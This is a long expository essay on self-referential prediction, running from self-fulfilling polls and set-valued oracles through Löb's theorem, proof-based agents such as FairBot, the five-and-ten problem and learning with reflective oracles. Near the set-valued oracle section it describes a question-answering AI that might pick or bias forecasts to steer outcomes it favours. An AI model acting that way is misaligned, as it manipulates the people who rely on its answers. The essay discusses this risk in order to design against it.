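In their simplest version, a single photon passes through an interferometer and reaches one of two detectors. If the forecast is detector 0, the controller shifts the phase of the light on one path by half a wavelength, which sends the photon to detector 1. If the forecast is detector 1, the controller leaves the phase unchanged and the photon goes to detector 0. In an ideal interferometer the photon's destination is certain in both cases, so the argument doesn't depend on quantum randomness.

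Some experiment is guaranteed to prove the predictor wrong only if the forecast can reach the controls during the run it predicts. Wani and colleagues propose control systems that block this route. The predictor can still analyse the experiment and help to adjust later runs, but the controller cannot use a forecast of the current run to change that run. Blocking the route removes the guarantee of error but does not make the predictor accurate.

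### Announcements that come true

In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, proved that a public prediction can come true even if people react to it. Suppose a poll announces that a share p of voters will support a candidate, and a share f(p) then does. The announcement is correct if f(p) = p, which makes p a fixed point of f.

Such a p must exist if f is continuous, meaning that a small enough change in the announcement changes the result only slightly. At p = 0 the result cannot be lower than the announcement, and at p = 1 it cannot be higher. As p rises from 0 to 1, the difference f(p) − p goes from zero or above to zero or below without jumping, so it must equal zero at some p. The original proofs used L. E. J. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which also covers announcements of several numbers at once.

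For example, suppose 60% would support the candidate if the poll announced 50%, and support falls by 0.2 points for every point the announced figure rises. If the pollster announces 60%, the candidate gets 58%, but an announcement of 58⅓% would be exactly right.

Scriven pointed out that voters may not respond continuously. Some may want to show support for a candidate without helping them win. Suppose 52% will vote for the candidate unless the poll predicts a win, in which case 4% of the electorate switch to the other side. Any announcement above 50% then produces 48%, and any other announcement produces 52%, so no announcement is correct. If the candidate started with 56%, the same switch would leave 52%, and the pollster could correctly announce 52%.

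Simon's pollster must also know how people would vote without a poll and how they respond to one. Scriven adds that a rich opponent who obtained the same information could work out what the pollster would announce and make it false.

A single contrary subject can respond to an announced probability in either of two ways. In the table, p is the announced probability that the subject will act. One subject acts with probability 1 − p. The other is certain to act if p is at most 1/2 and certain not to act if p is higher.

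| Announced p | Gradual response, 1 − p | Response with a jump |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

The gradual response has the fixed point 1/2. The other has none, because it jumps from 1 to 0 without taking any value in between. Scriven thought that a contrary subject could falsify predictions about frequencies just as easily as other predictions. If the prediction is that someone will choose from a certain group of options r% of the time, that person can do so (100 − r)% of the time. But when r is 50, this fulfils the prediction. To falsify that prediction too, the subject would have to choose a different frequency at 50, which makes the response jump.

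A deterministic box responds with probability 0 or 1, so if we announce a predicted probability to it, its response must either jump between 0 and 1 or be the same for every announcement. Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon's result requires a continuous response, so it does not help a predictor facing a box that reacts. Reflective oracles avoid the problem because a program receives random answers from the oracle and never reads the exact probability. They can therefore force the value 1/2 for a contrary program.

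*Reflexive measurements, self-inspection and self-representation* (Svozil, 2016) applies the same condition to physical measurement. If measuring a system changes every possible value into a different one, no value can still be right after the measurement. In classical physics the disturbance can in principle be as small as one likes, but in quantum physics every measurement exchanges at least one quantum.

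### Reporting a set of values

Sometimes more than one prediction would come true if announced. Ismael asks a predictor, "Is the answer to this question 'yes'?" The predictor will be right whether it answers "yes" or "no", like an adjudicator judging the self-confirming program. Since the question favours neither answer, the predictor can pick the one whose effects it prefers.

*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) proposes a way to remove this choice. In its example, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed. Her investors will read the answer, and it will affect how much money they provide and how hard everyone works. If the predictor announces 0.1 or 0.9, the probability of success becomes the number announced. An announcement of 0.8 would also come true, but this value is unstable, because a slightly different announcement would move the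 probability further from 0.8 than the announcement was. A predictor that picks one of these three numbers is therefore determining the startup's prospects rather than only forecasting them, as the founder asked.

Heitzig accepts that predictions influence people, since people ask for them in order to act on them, but worries that an AI system built only to answer questions could learn to pick answers that lead to outcomes it favours, such as a world that is easier to predict. An alternative is to ask what would happen if nobody read the answer, but this doesn't describe the founder's situation, because she will read it.

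Under Heitzig's proposal, the predictor reports a set C of probabilities. Let f(C) be the probability of success if the predictor reports C. The empty set ∅ means that the predictor refuses to answer, so f(∅) is the probability of success when the founder gets no information.

A simple requirement would be that f(C) belongs to C. But the sets {0.1} and {0.9} both meet it and have no member in common, so there is no single smallest answer. The set of all probabilities from 0 to 1 always meets it too, but tells the founder nothing. Heitzig therefore requires more:

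C = { f(C′) : C′ is a subset of C }.

The founder may pick any part of C and act as if the predictor had announced only that part. Every probability that can result must be in C, and C may contain no others.

A smallest set of this kind always exists, by a theorem of Bronisław Knaster and Alfred Tarski. To look for it, we start with the empty set. At each stage, the responses to all subsets of the current set form the next set. The sets can only grow, and every value in them must belong to any set that meets the requirement. If a stage adds nothing new, we have found the smallest set. If the sets keep growing forever, we may also have to add the values that they approach.

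In a numerical version of the startup example, the chance of success is 0.4 if the founder gets no answer. If the predictor announces 0.4, the chance falls to 0.31. Announcing 0.31 lowers it to 0.23, announcing 0.23 lowers it to 0.17, and so on towards 0.1. Heitzig's computation also includes announcements of several values. The smallest set contains the values from 0.10 to about 0.26 and some scattered values up to 0.40. It doesn't contain 0.8 or 0.9, because the process starts at 0.4 and moves down.

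An alternative rule requires the set to contain every number that would come true if announced. The smallest answer is then the range from 0.10 to 0.90. Heitzig leaves open which rule is better. Somebody still has to choose between them, but the designers can do so before anyone asks a question, which leaves the predictor no choice among answers.

The predictor must still estimate how people would respond to announcements that it never makes. It could influence the reported set by biasing these estimates, and no outcome would directly expose the error. Heitzig proposes training the part that makes the estimates for accuracy alone and letting a separate search compute the set, but lists how to estimate untested responses as an open question.

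### The answer for a contrary subject

For the box with two lights, let 1 stand for green and 0 for red. The box flashes green if it receives no prediction, so f(∅) = 1. It reverses a definite prediction, so f({1}) = 0 and f({0}) = 1. Suppose it responds to the set {0, 1} by flashing one of its lights with certainty, say red.

| Stage | Current set | Responses to its subsets | Next set |
|---|---|---|---|
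| 1 | ∅ | f(∅) = 1 | {1} |
| 2 | {1} | f(∅) = 1, f({1}) = 0 | {0, 1} |
| 3 | {0, 1} | f(∅) = 1, f({1}) = 0, f({0}) = 1, f({0, 1}) = 0 | {0, 1} |

The third stage adds nothing, so the answer is {0, 1}. The answer would be the same if the box flashed red without a prediction, or green after reading {0, 1}. But if the box responded to {0, 1} by choosing a light at random, we would have to add the probability of green to the set and continue.

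The answer {0, 1} excludes every probability strictly between 0 and 1, so the outcome will not be a matter of chance, however the box reads the answer. We still cannot tell from the answer which light will flash. Another contrary subject, which acts with probability 1 − p after reading p and with probability 1/2 after reading nothing, gets the answer {1/2}, and whether it acts is a matter of chance.

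The answer also shows that the prediction affects what the box does. If the box flashed green even after reading "green", the process would have stopped at {1}. A self-confirming subject, which does whatever is predicted, would therefore get the single value that describes what it does when it reads nothing.

However, a definite prediction can still be right when the smallest set is {0, 1}. Suppose a man will stay at home if he hears no prediction, but will go out if he hears any prediction. If 1 stands for going out, then f(∅) = 0 and every other response is 1, so the smallest set is again {0, 1}. Yet if the predictor had told him that he would go out, it would have been right. Heitzig's rule includes 0 because he might ignore the answer and stay at home.

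## Agents that reason about a choice while making it

An agent that reasons about its own choice has to make the prediction itself, while the box with two lights gets its prediction from somebody else. If the agent asks "will I do this?" and does the opposite of the answer, no answer is right, as with the contrary program. If it instead asks "is it provable that I will do this?", it may find no answer, because a proof from true axioms is never wrong but some true statements have no proof. This difference between truth and provability is why an agent that bases its choice on questions about provability always has exactly one consistent way to behave.

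### Proofs in place of verdicts

The usual setting is Peano arithmetic, a theory of the whole numbers with addition and multiplication. Its axioms include induction: if 0 has a property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it. A proof is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. An algorithm can check any proposed proof, so an algorithm can list all the provable sentences, but no algorithm can decide, for every sentence, whether it is provable.

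Since texts have numbers, arithmetic can express facts about its own proofs. We write □A for the sentence "Peano arithmetic proves A". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* lists three conditions that □ meets, which Martin Löb formulated in the 1950s:

1. If Peano arithmetic proves A, it also proves □A, because it can check the proof.
2. It proves that if "if A, then B" and A are both provable, so is B.
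3. It proves that if □A holds, so does □□A. This is the first condition, stated within the theory.

A theory is consistent if it proves no contradiction, and sound if it proves only true sentences. We assume Peano arithmetic is sound, as nearly all mathematicians do.

### An agent that acts if its inaction is provable

Suppose an agent searches through all proofs in Peano arithmetic and acts exactly when it finds a proof that it will not act. If such a proof existed, the agent would find it and act. Peano arithmetic could verify this finite run, so it would also prove that the agent acts, and it would be inconsistent. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, there is no such proof and the agent never acts.

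The agent therefore does not act, but its own theory cannot prove this. The sentence "the agent does not act" is a version of the one Kurt Gödel constructed in 1931, which is true exactly if it is unprovable. Peano arithmetic proves that if Peano arithmetic is consistent, the agent does not act. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent theory of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, so this result does not give a proof within Peano arithmetic that the agent does not act.

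An adjudicator that returned "fail" only after finding a proof of failure would give no verdict on this agent. This outcome is the third case in the argument about the contrary program.

A finite record can prove that an agent acted, whereas the claim that it never acts covers every step of an endless search. Cantone, Omodeo and Savino, in *Recursive Self-Identification at the Σ1/Π1 Boundary* (2026), study lists of true sentences that an algorithm can produce. Such a list can include every true sentence of the form "some number has this checkable property", but not every true sentence of the form "all numbers have this checkable property". The claim that the agent never acts has the second form.

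A real agent would have to stop searching at some point. Suppose it considers only proofs of up to a million symbols. It still does not act, for the same reason as before, but now Peano arithmetic can prove this, because a finite check of all texts of up to a million symbols shows that none is a suitable proof. The proof that the agent does not act must itself be longer than a million symbols, just as a correct verdict on the contrary program with a deadline had to come too late for the program to use.

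### An agent that acts if its action is provable

Another agent acts exactly when it finds a proof that it will act. This agent does act, although both outcomes seem possible. If there is a proof, the agent acts and the proof is right, and if there is none, it does not act and nothing false has been proved. The result follows from a theorem Löb proved in 1955, that sentences asserting their own provability are provable, which answered a question Leon Henkin had asked in 1952.

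Löb's theorem states that if Peano arithmetic proves "if □A, then A", it proves A. The proof uses a sentence L that refers to itself:

1. Choose L so that Peano arithmetic proves L equivalent to "if □L, then A".
2. Suppose L is provable. Then "if □L, then A" is provable, and by the third condition □L is provable too. By the second condition, A is then provable.
3. Peano arithmetic can carry out step 2, so it proves "if □L, then □A".
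4. We assumed that it proves "if □A, then A". It therefore proves "if □L, then A".
5. This sentence is equivalent to L, so Peano arithmetic proves L, and by the first condition it proves □L. Together with step 4, this gives A.

Let A be the sentence "the agent acts", and let □A mean that Peano arithmetic proves A. The agent's code implies that it acts if □A holds, and Peano arithmetic can prove this implication from the code. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic therefore proves A, so the agent's search for a proof of A eventually succeeds.

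If Peano arithmetic is sound, "if □A, then A" is true for every sentence A. The theorem is surprising because Peano arithmetic can prove this only for sentences that it already proves. When A is 0 = 1, the theorem becomes Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, since "if □(0 = 1), then 0 = 1" amounts to the claim that Peano arithmetic is consistent.

The result also depends on how the agent searches. *Self-Reference in Arithmetic* (Halbach 2021) describes a construction that Georg Kreisel used to answer Henkin in 1953. In terms of agents, it amounts to a search that ignores any proof of the sentence "this agent acts". Such an agent does not act, and Peano arithmetic proves that it doesn't. There is therefore no proof that it acts for the search to ignore, so the altered search finds exactly the provable sentences, as the original does, but the agent behaves differently. Löb's theorem does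 not apply because the altered notion of provability violates the theorem's conditions.

### The logic GL

These arguments use only a few facts about provability, which logicians have collected in a system called GL, after Gödel and Löb. Its formulas consist of letters for sentences, "and", "or", "not" and □. GL adds three things to ordinary logic: the second condition above, Löb's theorem in the form "if □(if □A, then A), then □A", and a rule that turns any theorem A into □A. Robert Solovay showed in 1976 that GL proves a formula exactly when Peano arithmetic proves every sentence obtained by replacing the formula's letters with arithmetical sentences.

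The provability logic GL is decidable, although Peano arithmetic is not. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, deciding whether a formula is a theorem of GL is PSPACE-complete. Deciding whether a repeated verdict settles is also PSPACE-complete.

In 1975 Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin independently proved that a self-referring definition of the form "p if and only if F(p)" has a solution in GL if p occurs in F only inside a □. An algorithm can find a solution that doesn't contain p, and any two solutions are provably equivalent. "The agent acts if and only if its inaction is provable" is such a definition. Its solution is □(0 = 1), so the agent acts if and only if Peano arithmetic is inconsistent.

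If a definition mentions no other unknown sentences, we can find its solution by filling in a table of levels 0, 1, 2 and so on. □A holds at a level if A holds at every lower level. Level 0 has no lower levels, so everything counts as provable there. A sentence is provable if it holds at every level, and true if it holds at every level from some point on.

| Agent acts if and only if | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
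|---|---|---|---|---|
| its inaction is provable | acts | does not act | does not act | does not act |
| its action is provable | acts | acts | acts | acts |

In the first row, the agent acts at level 0, so its inaction is false there and cannot be proved at any later level. The agent therefore never acts again, and its inaction is true from level 1 on but still unprovable. In the second row, the action is true at every level, so it is provable.

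Each level here depends on all earlier levels, whereas each round of verdicts depended only on the round before it. Once □A becomes false, it stays false, so the agent's behaviour can change only finitely often.

| Agent's rule | If it reads a definite verdict | If it searches for a proof |
|---|---|---|
| Act on "you will not act" | no verdict is correct | it does not act, and no proof shows this |
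| Act on "you will act" | both verdicts are correct | it acts, and a proof shows this |

### Programs that cooperate by proof

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) applied this logic to games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. For example, they might each get 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a player who defects alone gets 3 and leaves the other with 0. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

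Here the players are programs that can read each other's code. A program could cooperate only with exact copies of itself, but then two programs that differ only by a blank line would defect against each other. It could instead simulate its opponent, but if the opponent does the same, neither simulation ends.

FairBot cooperates exactly when it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. Suppose two FairBots play each other, perhaps written by different people in different programming languages. If there is a proof that both cooperate, each will find a proof that the other cooperates, so both will cooperate. Peano arithmetic can prove this conditional, so by Löb's theorem it also proves that both cooperate. FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, because that would require a proof of a false statement.

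FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, which always cooperates, although FairBot would score higher by defecting. In addition to FairBot's test, PrudentBot requires a proof that the opponent would defect against DefectBot, which always defects.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot | both cooperate | both defect | both cooperate | both cooperate |
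| PrudentBot | only CooperateBot cooperates | both defect | both cooperate | both cooperate |

PrudentBot has to use a theory stronger than Peano arithmetic for its second test. FairBot defects against DefectBot because there is no proof that DefectBot will cooperate. But Peano arithmetic cannot prove that no such proof exists, because it would then prove its own consistency. PrudentBot therefore adds an axiom stating that Peano arithmetic is consistent.

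Barasz and colleagues call these programs modal agents, because a formula of provability logic describes each one's behaviour. The uniqueness theorem guarantees that when any two modal agents play each other, the outcome is definite and depends only on their formulas. No program is best against every opponent, since an opponent can always punish some feature of its code.

These programs have unlimited time to search for proofs. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) proved a version of Löb's theorem for agents with limited resources. These agents can also reach mutual cooperation. Barasz and colleagues warn against applying such results to people or governments, which cannot reliably exchange their source code.

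### The five-and-ten problem

FairBot looks for proofs about its opponent, whereas an agent Vladimir Slepnev described in 2011 looks for proofs about its own options. The agent is a model of updateless decision theory, which deals with situations that may depend on what the agent's algorithm returns. For each option, it looks for a proof of a sentence of the form "if I take this option, I get this amount", then takes the option with the highest proven amount.

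Newcomb's problem shows why an agent might want to reason this way. One box contains $1,000, and a second contains $1,000,000 only if a predictor expects the agent to leave the first box. If the predictor runs the agent's code, its prediction always matches the agent's choice. The agent can then prove that it gets $1,000,000 if it takes only the second box, and $1,000 if it takes both.

However, this method can fail in a much simpler situation. Suppose the agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It should take the $10, but a proof about itself can lead it to take the $5.

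In logic, "if A, then B" counts as true whenever A is false. If the agent doesn't take the $10, the sentence "if the agent takes the $10, it gets $0" is true, although it wrongly describes what would have happened. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, studies agents with an oracle that answers whether a sentence is provable. Suppose such an agent tests possible amounts for each option in a fixed order and accepts the first one with a provable conditional. For the $5 bill it starts with $5, and for the $10 bill it starts with $0. Peano arithmetic can then reason as follows:

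1. Suppose it is provable that the agent does not take the $10.
2. Then "if the agent takes the $10, it gets $0" is provable. The agent tests this amount first, so it values the $10 bill at $0.
3. "If the agent takes the $5, it gets $5" is provable from the rules of the situation, so the agent values the $5 bill at $5.
4. The agent therefore takes the $5 and leaves the $10.

This reasoning proves that if there is a proof that the agent does not take the $10, then the agent does not take it. By Löb's theorem, there is therefore a proof that the agent does not take the $10. The supposition in step 1 is then true, and the agent takes the $5, having relied only on sentences that have valid proofs.

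The agent's choice depends on the order of the tests. If the agent tested the value $10 first when evaluating the $10 bill, it would value that bill correctly even under the supposition in step 1, and would take it. Benson-Tilsen concludes that knowing the order of its own search can make an agent worse off.

*An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (Slepnev, writing as cousin_it, 2012) gives an example without an oracle. The agent checks a proof supplied by a separate module and acts on it if it is valid. The module searches only for a proof that the agent gets $5 if it takes the $5 and at most $5 if it does not. If such a proof exists, the module finds it and the agent takes the $5, which makes both claims true, so by Löb's theorem the proof exists. Checking every proof therefore does not protect an agent from a module that selects which valid proofs to supply.

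This could also happen by accident. Slepnev imagines a case where the better option's payoff takes a long computation. The natural proof that this option is better then becomes long, while the misleading proof stays about the same length because it can skip the computation. An agent that prefers short proofs might find the misleading one first.

Some agents avoid the problem because they do not compare their options. Such an agent might take any option that provably earns at least $7. If it takes an option for this reason, the condition in "if I take this option, I get at least $7" is true, so the agent does get at least $7. But according to Fallenstein's *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism* (2013), the problem returns if the agent has a default option and leaves it only for something provably better. If the default is the $10 bill, the agent may prove "if I take the $10,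 I get $1" and take the $5 instead, which makes the condition false.

### Doing what one proves one will not do

Slepnev's *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011) blocks the misleading proofs with a rule that Vladimir Nesov had suggested:

1. If it is provable that the agent will not take some option, it takes that option at once.
2. Otherwise, it finds a provable amount for each option.
3. It takes the option with the highest amount.

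The first step is known as "playing chicken with the universe". If Peano arithmetic proved that the agent will not take the $10, the agent would take it, making the theorem false. Since Peano arithmetic is sound, no such proof exists, and the same holds for the $5. Peano arithmetic also cannot prove that the agent gets $0 if it takes the $10. It already proves that the agent gets $10 if it takes the $10, so the two results together would prove that the agent does not take the $10, which is unprovable. The agent therefore values both bills correctly and takes the $10.

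For each option, the first step works like the agent that acts if its inaction is provable. That agent never acts, but its theory can't prove this. Likewise, the first step never leads to an action, but Peano arithmetic can't prove that it never will. If Peano arithmetic proved that the agent takes the $10, it would also prove that the agent doesn't take the $5, and the agent would then take the $5. If we also assume that Peano arithmetic is sound, we can still prove that the agent takes the $10.

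Benson-Tilsen proved that an agent that tests amounts in a fixed order can guarantee the best result in every situation only by starting with the highest possible amount for every option, or with a symbol for infinity. This has the same effect as the rule, because a proof that the agent will not take an option would make that option look better than any real one.

Benson-Tilsen finds it unsatisfying that the rule prevents the agent from predicting itself. It is also unclear whether an agent that could rewrite its own code would keep the rule. The guarantee also depends on the oracle, since an ordinary search for a proof that does not exist never ends. An agent could search only for proofs up to a certain length, but nothing in the situation determines which length its designers should choose.

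The rule also leaves some misleading conditionals in place. Suppose an offer pays $10 if Peano arithmetic is consistent and nothing if it is not, while refusing pays $5. Peano arithmetic is consistent, so accepting would earn $10. *A counterexample to an informal conjecture on proof length and logical counterfactuals* describes an agent that refuses, because it accepts only if it can prove "if I accept, I get $10", which means "if I accept, Peano arithmetic is consistent". If the agent did accept, Peano arithmetic could also prove that it accepted, and would then prove its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, it would be inconsistent. This argument proves the misleading conditional "if I accept, I get nothing".

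Adding the blocking rule would not help here. With the rule, the agent would also accept if it found a proof that it will refuse, but this too would make the theory inconsistent. Although Peano arithmetic cannot prove that the agent refuses, the conditional "if I accept, I get nothing" is still provable. The agent would need a better account of what would happen if it acted differently.

Using probabilities instead of proofs does not remove the difficulty either. An agent might calculate how much money it can expect, given that it takes the $10, but if it is certain that it won't take the $10, this calculation divides by zero. The agent could follow a rule of taking any option it gives probability 0, but Benson-Tilsen notes that this may only lead it to give such options an infinitely small probability instead.

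### Whether deliberation excludes prediction

Philosophers had arrived at a related question without using programs or proofs. Many believe that people cannot know what they will choose while they are still deciding. Wolfgang Spohn in 1977, and later Isaac Levi, made the stronger claim that a deliberating agent cannot even assign probabilities to its own options. Levi's slogan was that deliberation crowds out prediction. *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, his reply to a critic, rules out any probability distribution over the options, even a vague one.

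Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002), sets out the main argument, which identifies a person's probabilities with the odds at which they would bet. Suppose a diner is choosing between red and white wine, and would switch from red to white for any gain above $3. A bet on white that costs $6 and pays $10 is worth taking, because the diner can then order white and make $4. A bet that costs 60 cents and pays $1 has the same odds, but the gain is only 40 cents, so the diner declines it and orders red. The decision to bet depends on the size of the gain and on how much the diner likes each wine, so no particular odds express how likely the diner is to order white.

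A second argument is that such probabilities would be useless, because the diner should choose by comparing the wines, not by estimating which one they will order.

Rabinowicz finds neither argument convincing. The first shows that bets are a poor way to measure these probabilities, since the offer of a bet can change the choice, but it does not show that the probabilities don't exist. Similarly, voters can have preferences before a poll even if the poll affects the election.

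In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016), Hájek rejects the thesis altogether. If it were true, a person's probabilities would have gaps whenever they deliberated, and standard rules for conditional probability and for learning from evidence would run into trouble. Hájek also argues that probabilities for one's own choices could have many uses. For example, the diner may have to order the main course before choosing a wine, and could take into account that they will probably choose red.

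In a different reply, James Joyce grants that beliefs about one's own choice do not help to justify it, but thinks they are needed to explain how deliberation leads to action. To regard an option as open, people must believe that deciding on it would bring it about. Joyce also argues that beliefs about one's own decisions are self-fulfilling. On this view, a person making a decision is like the self-confirming program, in that more than one prediction would be right and the decision settles which one is.

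Liu and Price argue in *Ramsey and Joyce on deliberation and prediction* that much of the dispute is about words. The thesis holds if probabilities are defined as betting odds, but fails if the definition also allows other evidence of what a person expects. This seems right about the betting argument, which is convincing only to someone who accepts its definition of probability.

A person can predict their own action with certainty without having decided on it. *Prediction and Decision* (2026) gives the example of neuroscientists who put a chip in a volunteer's brain and announce that it will send the volunteer for a walk at lunchtime. The volunteer predicts the walk but has not decided to take it. According to the paper, both predictions and decisions give people a view of their future, but a prediction rests on evidence and a decision on reasons for acting.

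### What the diagonal argument adds

The diagonal argument does not support Spohn and Levi's thesis that deliberating agents cannot assign probabilities to their options. The argument concerns agents that do the opposite of what is predicted, and most people choosing a wine don't do this. A diner who predicts "red" and still prefers red will order it, so the prediction will be right. The thesis is supposed to cover this diner too.

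The diagonal argument creates difficulties for predictions made with certainty, but with a reflective oracle, even a program that does the opposite of what is predicted has a correct probability, 1/2. Spohn and Levi's arguments would exclude that probability too, because they rule out any probability an agent assigns to its own choice while deliberating.

*Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) separates the thesis from the claim that nobody can always predict what a free agent will do, even if the agent does not choose at random and the predictor has full information about it. The diagonal argument is closer to this second claim, but supports it only when the agent can access the prediction before acting.

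The five-and-ten problem comes closer to supporting a weaker claim, that agents should not be certain of their choice while still comparing options. An agent that has proved it will leave the $10 can no longer use ordinary conditionals to work out what would happen if it took the money. The blocking rule protects the comparison by preventing such proofs.

But this problem affects only agents that evaluate their options in a particular way. For example, two FairBots cooperate, and each can prove that it will. The agent that acts if its action is provable even needs a proof about itself, because it would otherwise do nothing.

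## Agents that learn to predict themselves

A learner has to predict itself from experience, whereas an agent that searches for proofs works out what follows from its own source code. The learner assigns probabilities to a range of hypotheses and adjusts them as evidence comes in. This works well only if the truth is among the hypotheses. When a learner predicts itself, or predicts others who are predicting it, the truth includes how the learner itself chooses.

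A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, after every possible history of what the agent has done and seen. Suppose a learner considers a list of deterministic policies π₁, π₂, π₃ and so on. In round t, a contrary policy computes what π<sub>t</sub> would do and takes a different action. It differs from each π<sub>t</sub> in round t, so it is not on the list. If it is added, the longer list has a contrary policy of its own.

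In Matching Pennies, the second player wins if the coins differ, so that player does best by predicting the first player's coin and choosing the opposite. A player who considers many hypotheses about the opponent, and chooses the best response to all of them together, may therefore follow a policy that is not among those hypotheses. An opponent who considers the same hypotheses then has no way to learn what this player is doing.

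### The grain of truth

In 1993 the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who repeat the same game forever without knowing each other's strategies. Each player starts with a probability for every strategy they think the others might use, updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, and always plays a best response to their current beliefs. Kalai and Lehrer proved that the players eventually come close to playing a Nash equilibrium if their beliefs contain a "grain of truth", meaning that each player gives the strategies the others actually use some positive probability.

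A small starting probability is enough because Bayes' rule quickly raises the probability of a hypothesis that predicts correctly. Suppose one hypothesis predicts every coin the opponent will choose, while another treats each choice as a fair toss. Each round doubles the odds in favour of the first, so even if it started at odds of one to a million, it would be ahead after 20 rounds. But a hypothesis that starts with probability zero stays at zero, whatever the evidence.

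The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of policies for which such beliefs are possible. Wyeth and colleagues state two requirements. First, a player's beliefs must not rule out anything that can happen when the other players follow any policies from the class. Second, some best response to those beliefs must also belong to the class, because the other players must be able to learn it too.

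Kalai and Lehrer gave a small example, for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, of a class of policies that contains best responses to its own members. Every policy in the class defects forever once either player has defected. The policies differ only in when they defect first, and one never does. Suppose a player is sure that the opponent will cooperate through round 10 and then defect. If the player cares enough about future rounds, the best response is to cooperate through round 9 and defect from round 10, which is also in the class. The best response stays in the class even if the player is unsure when the opponent will defect. However, no policy in the class ever returns to cooperation after a defection, and the class fits only this game.

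The class of all policies contains every best response, but it is uncountable, so no player can give each of its members a positive probability. A player can do this for the computable policies, which are countable, but the best response to beliefs that cover them all is in general not computable.

### Nachbar's impossibility result

John Nachbar proved in 1997 and 2005 that this difficulty is quite general. In repeated games like Matching Pennies, no class of policies can meet all of the following conditions, as Wyeth and colleagues summarise them:

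- **Learnability:** each player learns to predict the other's actions.
- **Caution and symmetry:** simple changes to a policy, such as swapping the names of two actions, never lead out of the class.
- **Purity:** for every policy in the class that randomises, the class also contains a deterministic policy that only ever takes actions to which the first gives more than some fixed probability.
- **Consistency:** each player always has a policy in the class that is close to a best response.

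The conflict is easiest to see if the first player in Matching Pennies has a deterministic best response b. The second player could work out b's choice in each round and pick the other side. That policy is a simple change to b, so it belongs to the class, and the first player will learn to predict it. From then on, the first player could win every round by matching the predicted coin. But b loses every round, so it is not a best response. If the first player randomises, purity guarantees a deterministic best response, and the same argument applies.

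### A class that contains its own best responses

Wyeth and colleagues avoid this result by giving up purity. Their class contains every policy that a program can carry out using coin tosses and one fixed reflective oracle, which may answer at random in borderline cases. Leike and colleagues introduced the idea in a 2016 paper, but according to Wyeth and colleagues, that paper did not fully state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's problem.

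The proof that the class has a grain of truth depends on three facts:

1. An algorithm can list the class, although none can list exactly the ordinary programs that always halt. The list can include every program, because the oracle assigns outputs to runs that never halt, so each program yields a complete policy.
2. The class contains a policy ζ (zeta) that covers all the others. For each policy in the class there is a fixed fraction, such as one millionth, and ζ gives every series of actions at least that fraction of the probability the policy gives it. A player who expects the opponent to follow ζ therefore rules out nothing that a member of the class might do.
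3. The class contains a best response to ζ. A program with the oracle can estimate the value of each action as precisely as it likes. Estimates alone could never establish that two values are exactly equal, so a program that waited for a clear winner might wait forever. A single call to the oracle settles the choice, because the oracle may return either answer in a tie.

The second fact is the hardest to prove. The natural way to build ζ is as a weighted average of all the policies. In the general case, the program for ζ has to divide by a probability that ζ itself assigns to past actions. The program gets its own code through the recursion theorem and queries the oracle for this probability. The calculation ends because the program does not have to run itself to get the answer.

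Kalai and Lehrer's theorem implies that players who expect ζ from each other and respond optimally will, with probability 1, eventually play almost as they would in an approximate Nash equilibrium. In Matching Pennies, if the players care little about future rounds, both will eventually choose heads about half of the time. A Bayesian player always has a deterministic best response, but that policy may lie outside the class. The best responses in the class use the oracle to randomise when two actions are equally good.

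Purity fails for a version of the contrary policy. In round t, this policy asks the oracle whether the t-th program on the list is more likely than not to choose heads, then does the opposite of the answer. If the t-th program is deterministic, the contrary policy has no chance of making the same choice in that round. Purity would require some deterministic policy in the class to take only actions that the contrary policy sometimes takes, but every deterministic policy in the class breaks this rule in at least one round.

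This contrary policy belongs to the class, so it must be on the list, say as program 500. In round 500 it queries the oracle about its own choice. The oracle's only consistent answer is a fair coin toss, so the policy chooses heads with probability 1/2 and no contradiction arises. With deterministic policies, the same step proved that the contrary policy was not on the list.

Dean Foster and Peyton Young published another impossibility result in 2001. If every reward changes by a tiny random amount, two actions are almost never exactly equally good, so rational players almost never randomise, and in Matching Pennies they fail to learn to predict each other. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class does not allow arbitrary real numbers as rewards. The oracle can also complete programs that never halt in more than one way, and this affects the players' expectations enough to make two actions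 exactly equally good. The theorems are therefore compatible, but the solution needs ties that a small outside disturbance would break.

The policies are limit-computable if we choose a limit-computable reflective oracle, because a program with that oracle can estimate each policy's probabilities to any precision. Whichever reflective oracle we choose, the class also contains every computable policy, so players can learn to predict both ordinary programs and each other.

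These results assume that the players know which game they are playing. If they do not, a Bayesian player may never find out, because it may consider every experiment too dangerous. Wyeth and colleagues therefore use Thompson sampling, in which a player picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probability, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again. In any computable game, the probability that such a player plays close to a best response converges to 1. This holds even if the players start without knowing that the others exist.

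### Predicting one's own actions instead of planning them

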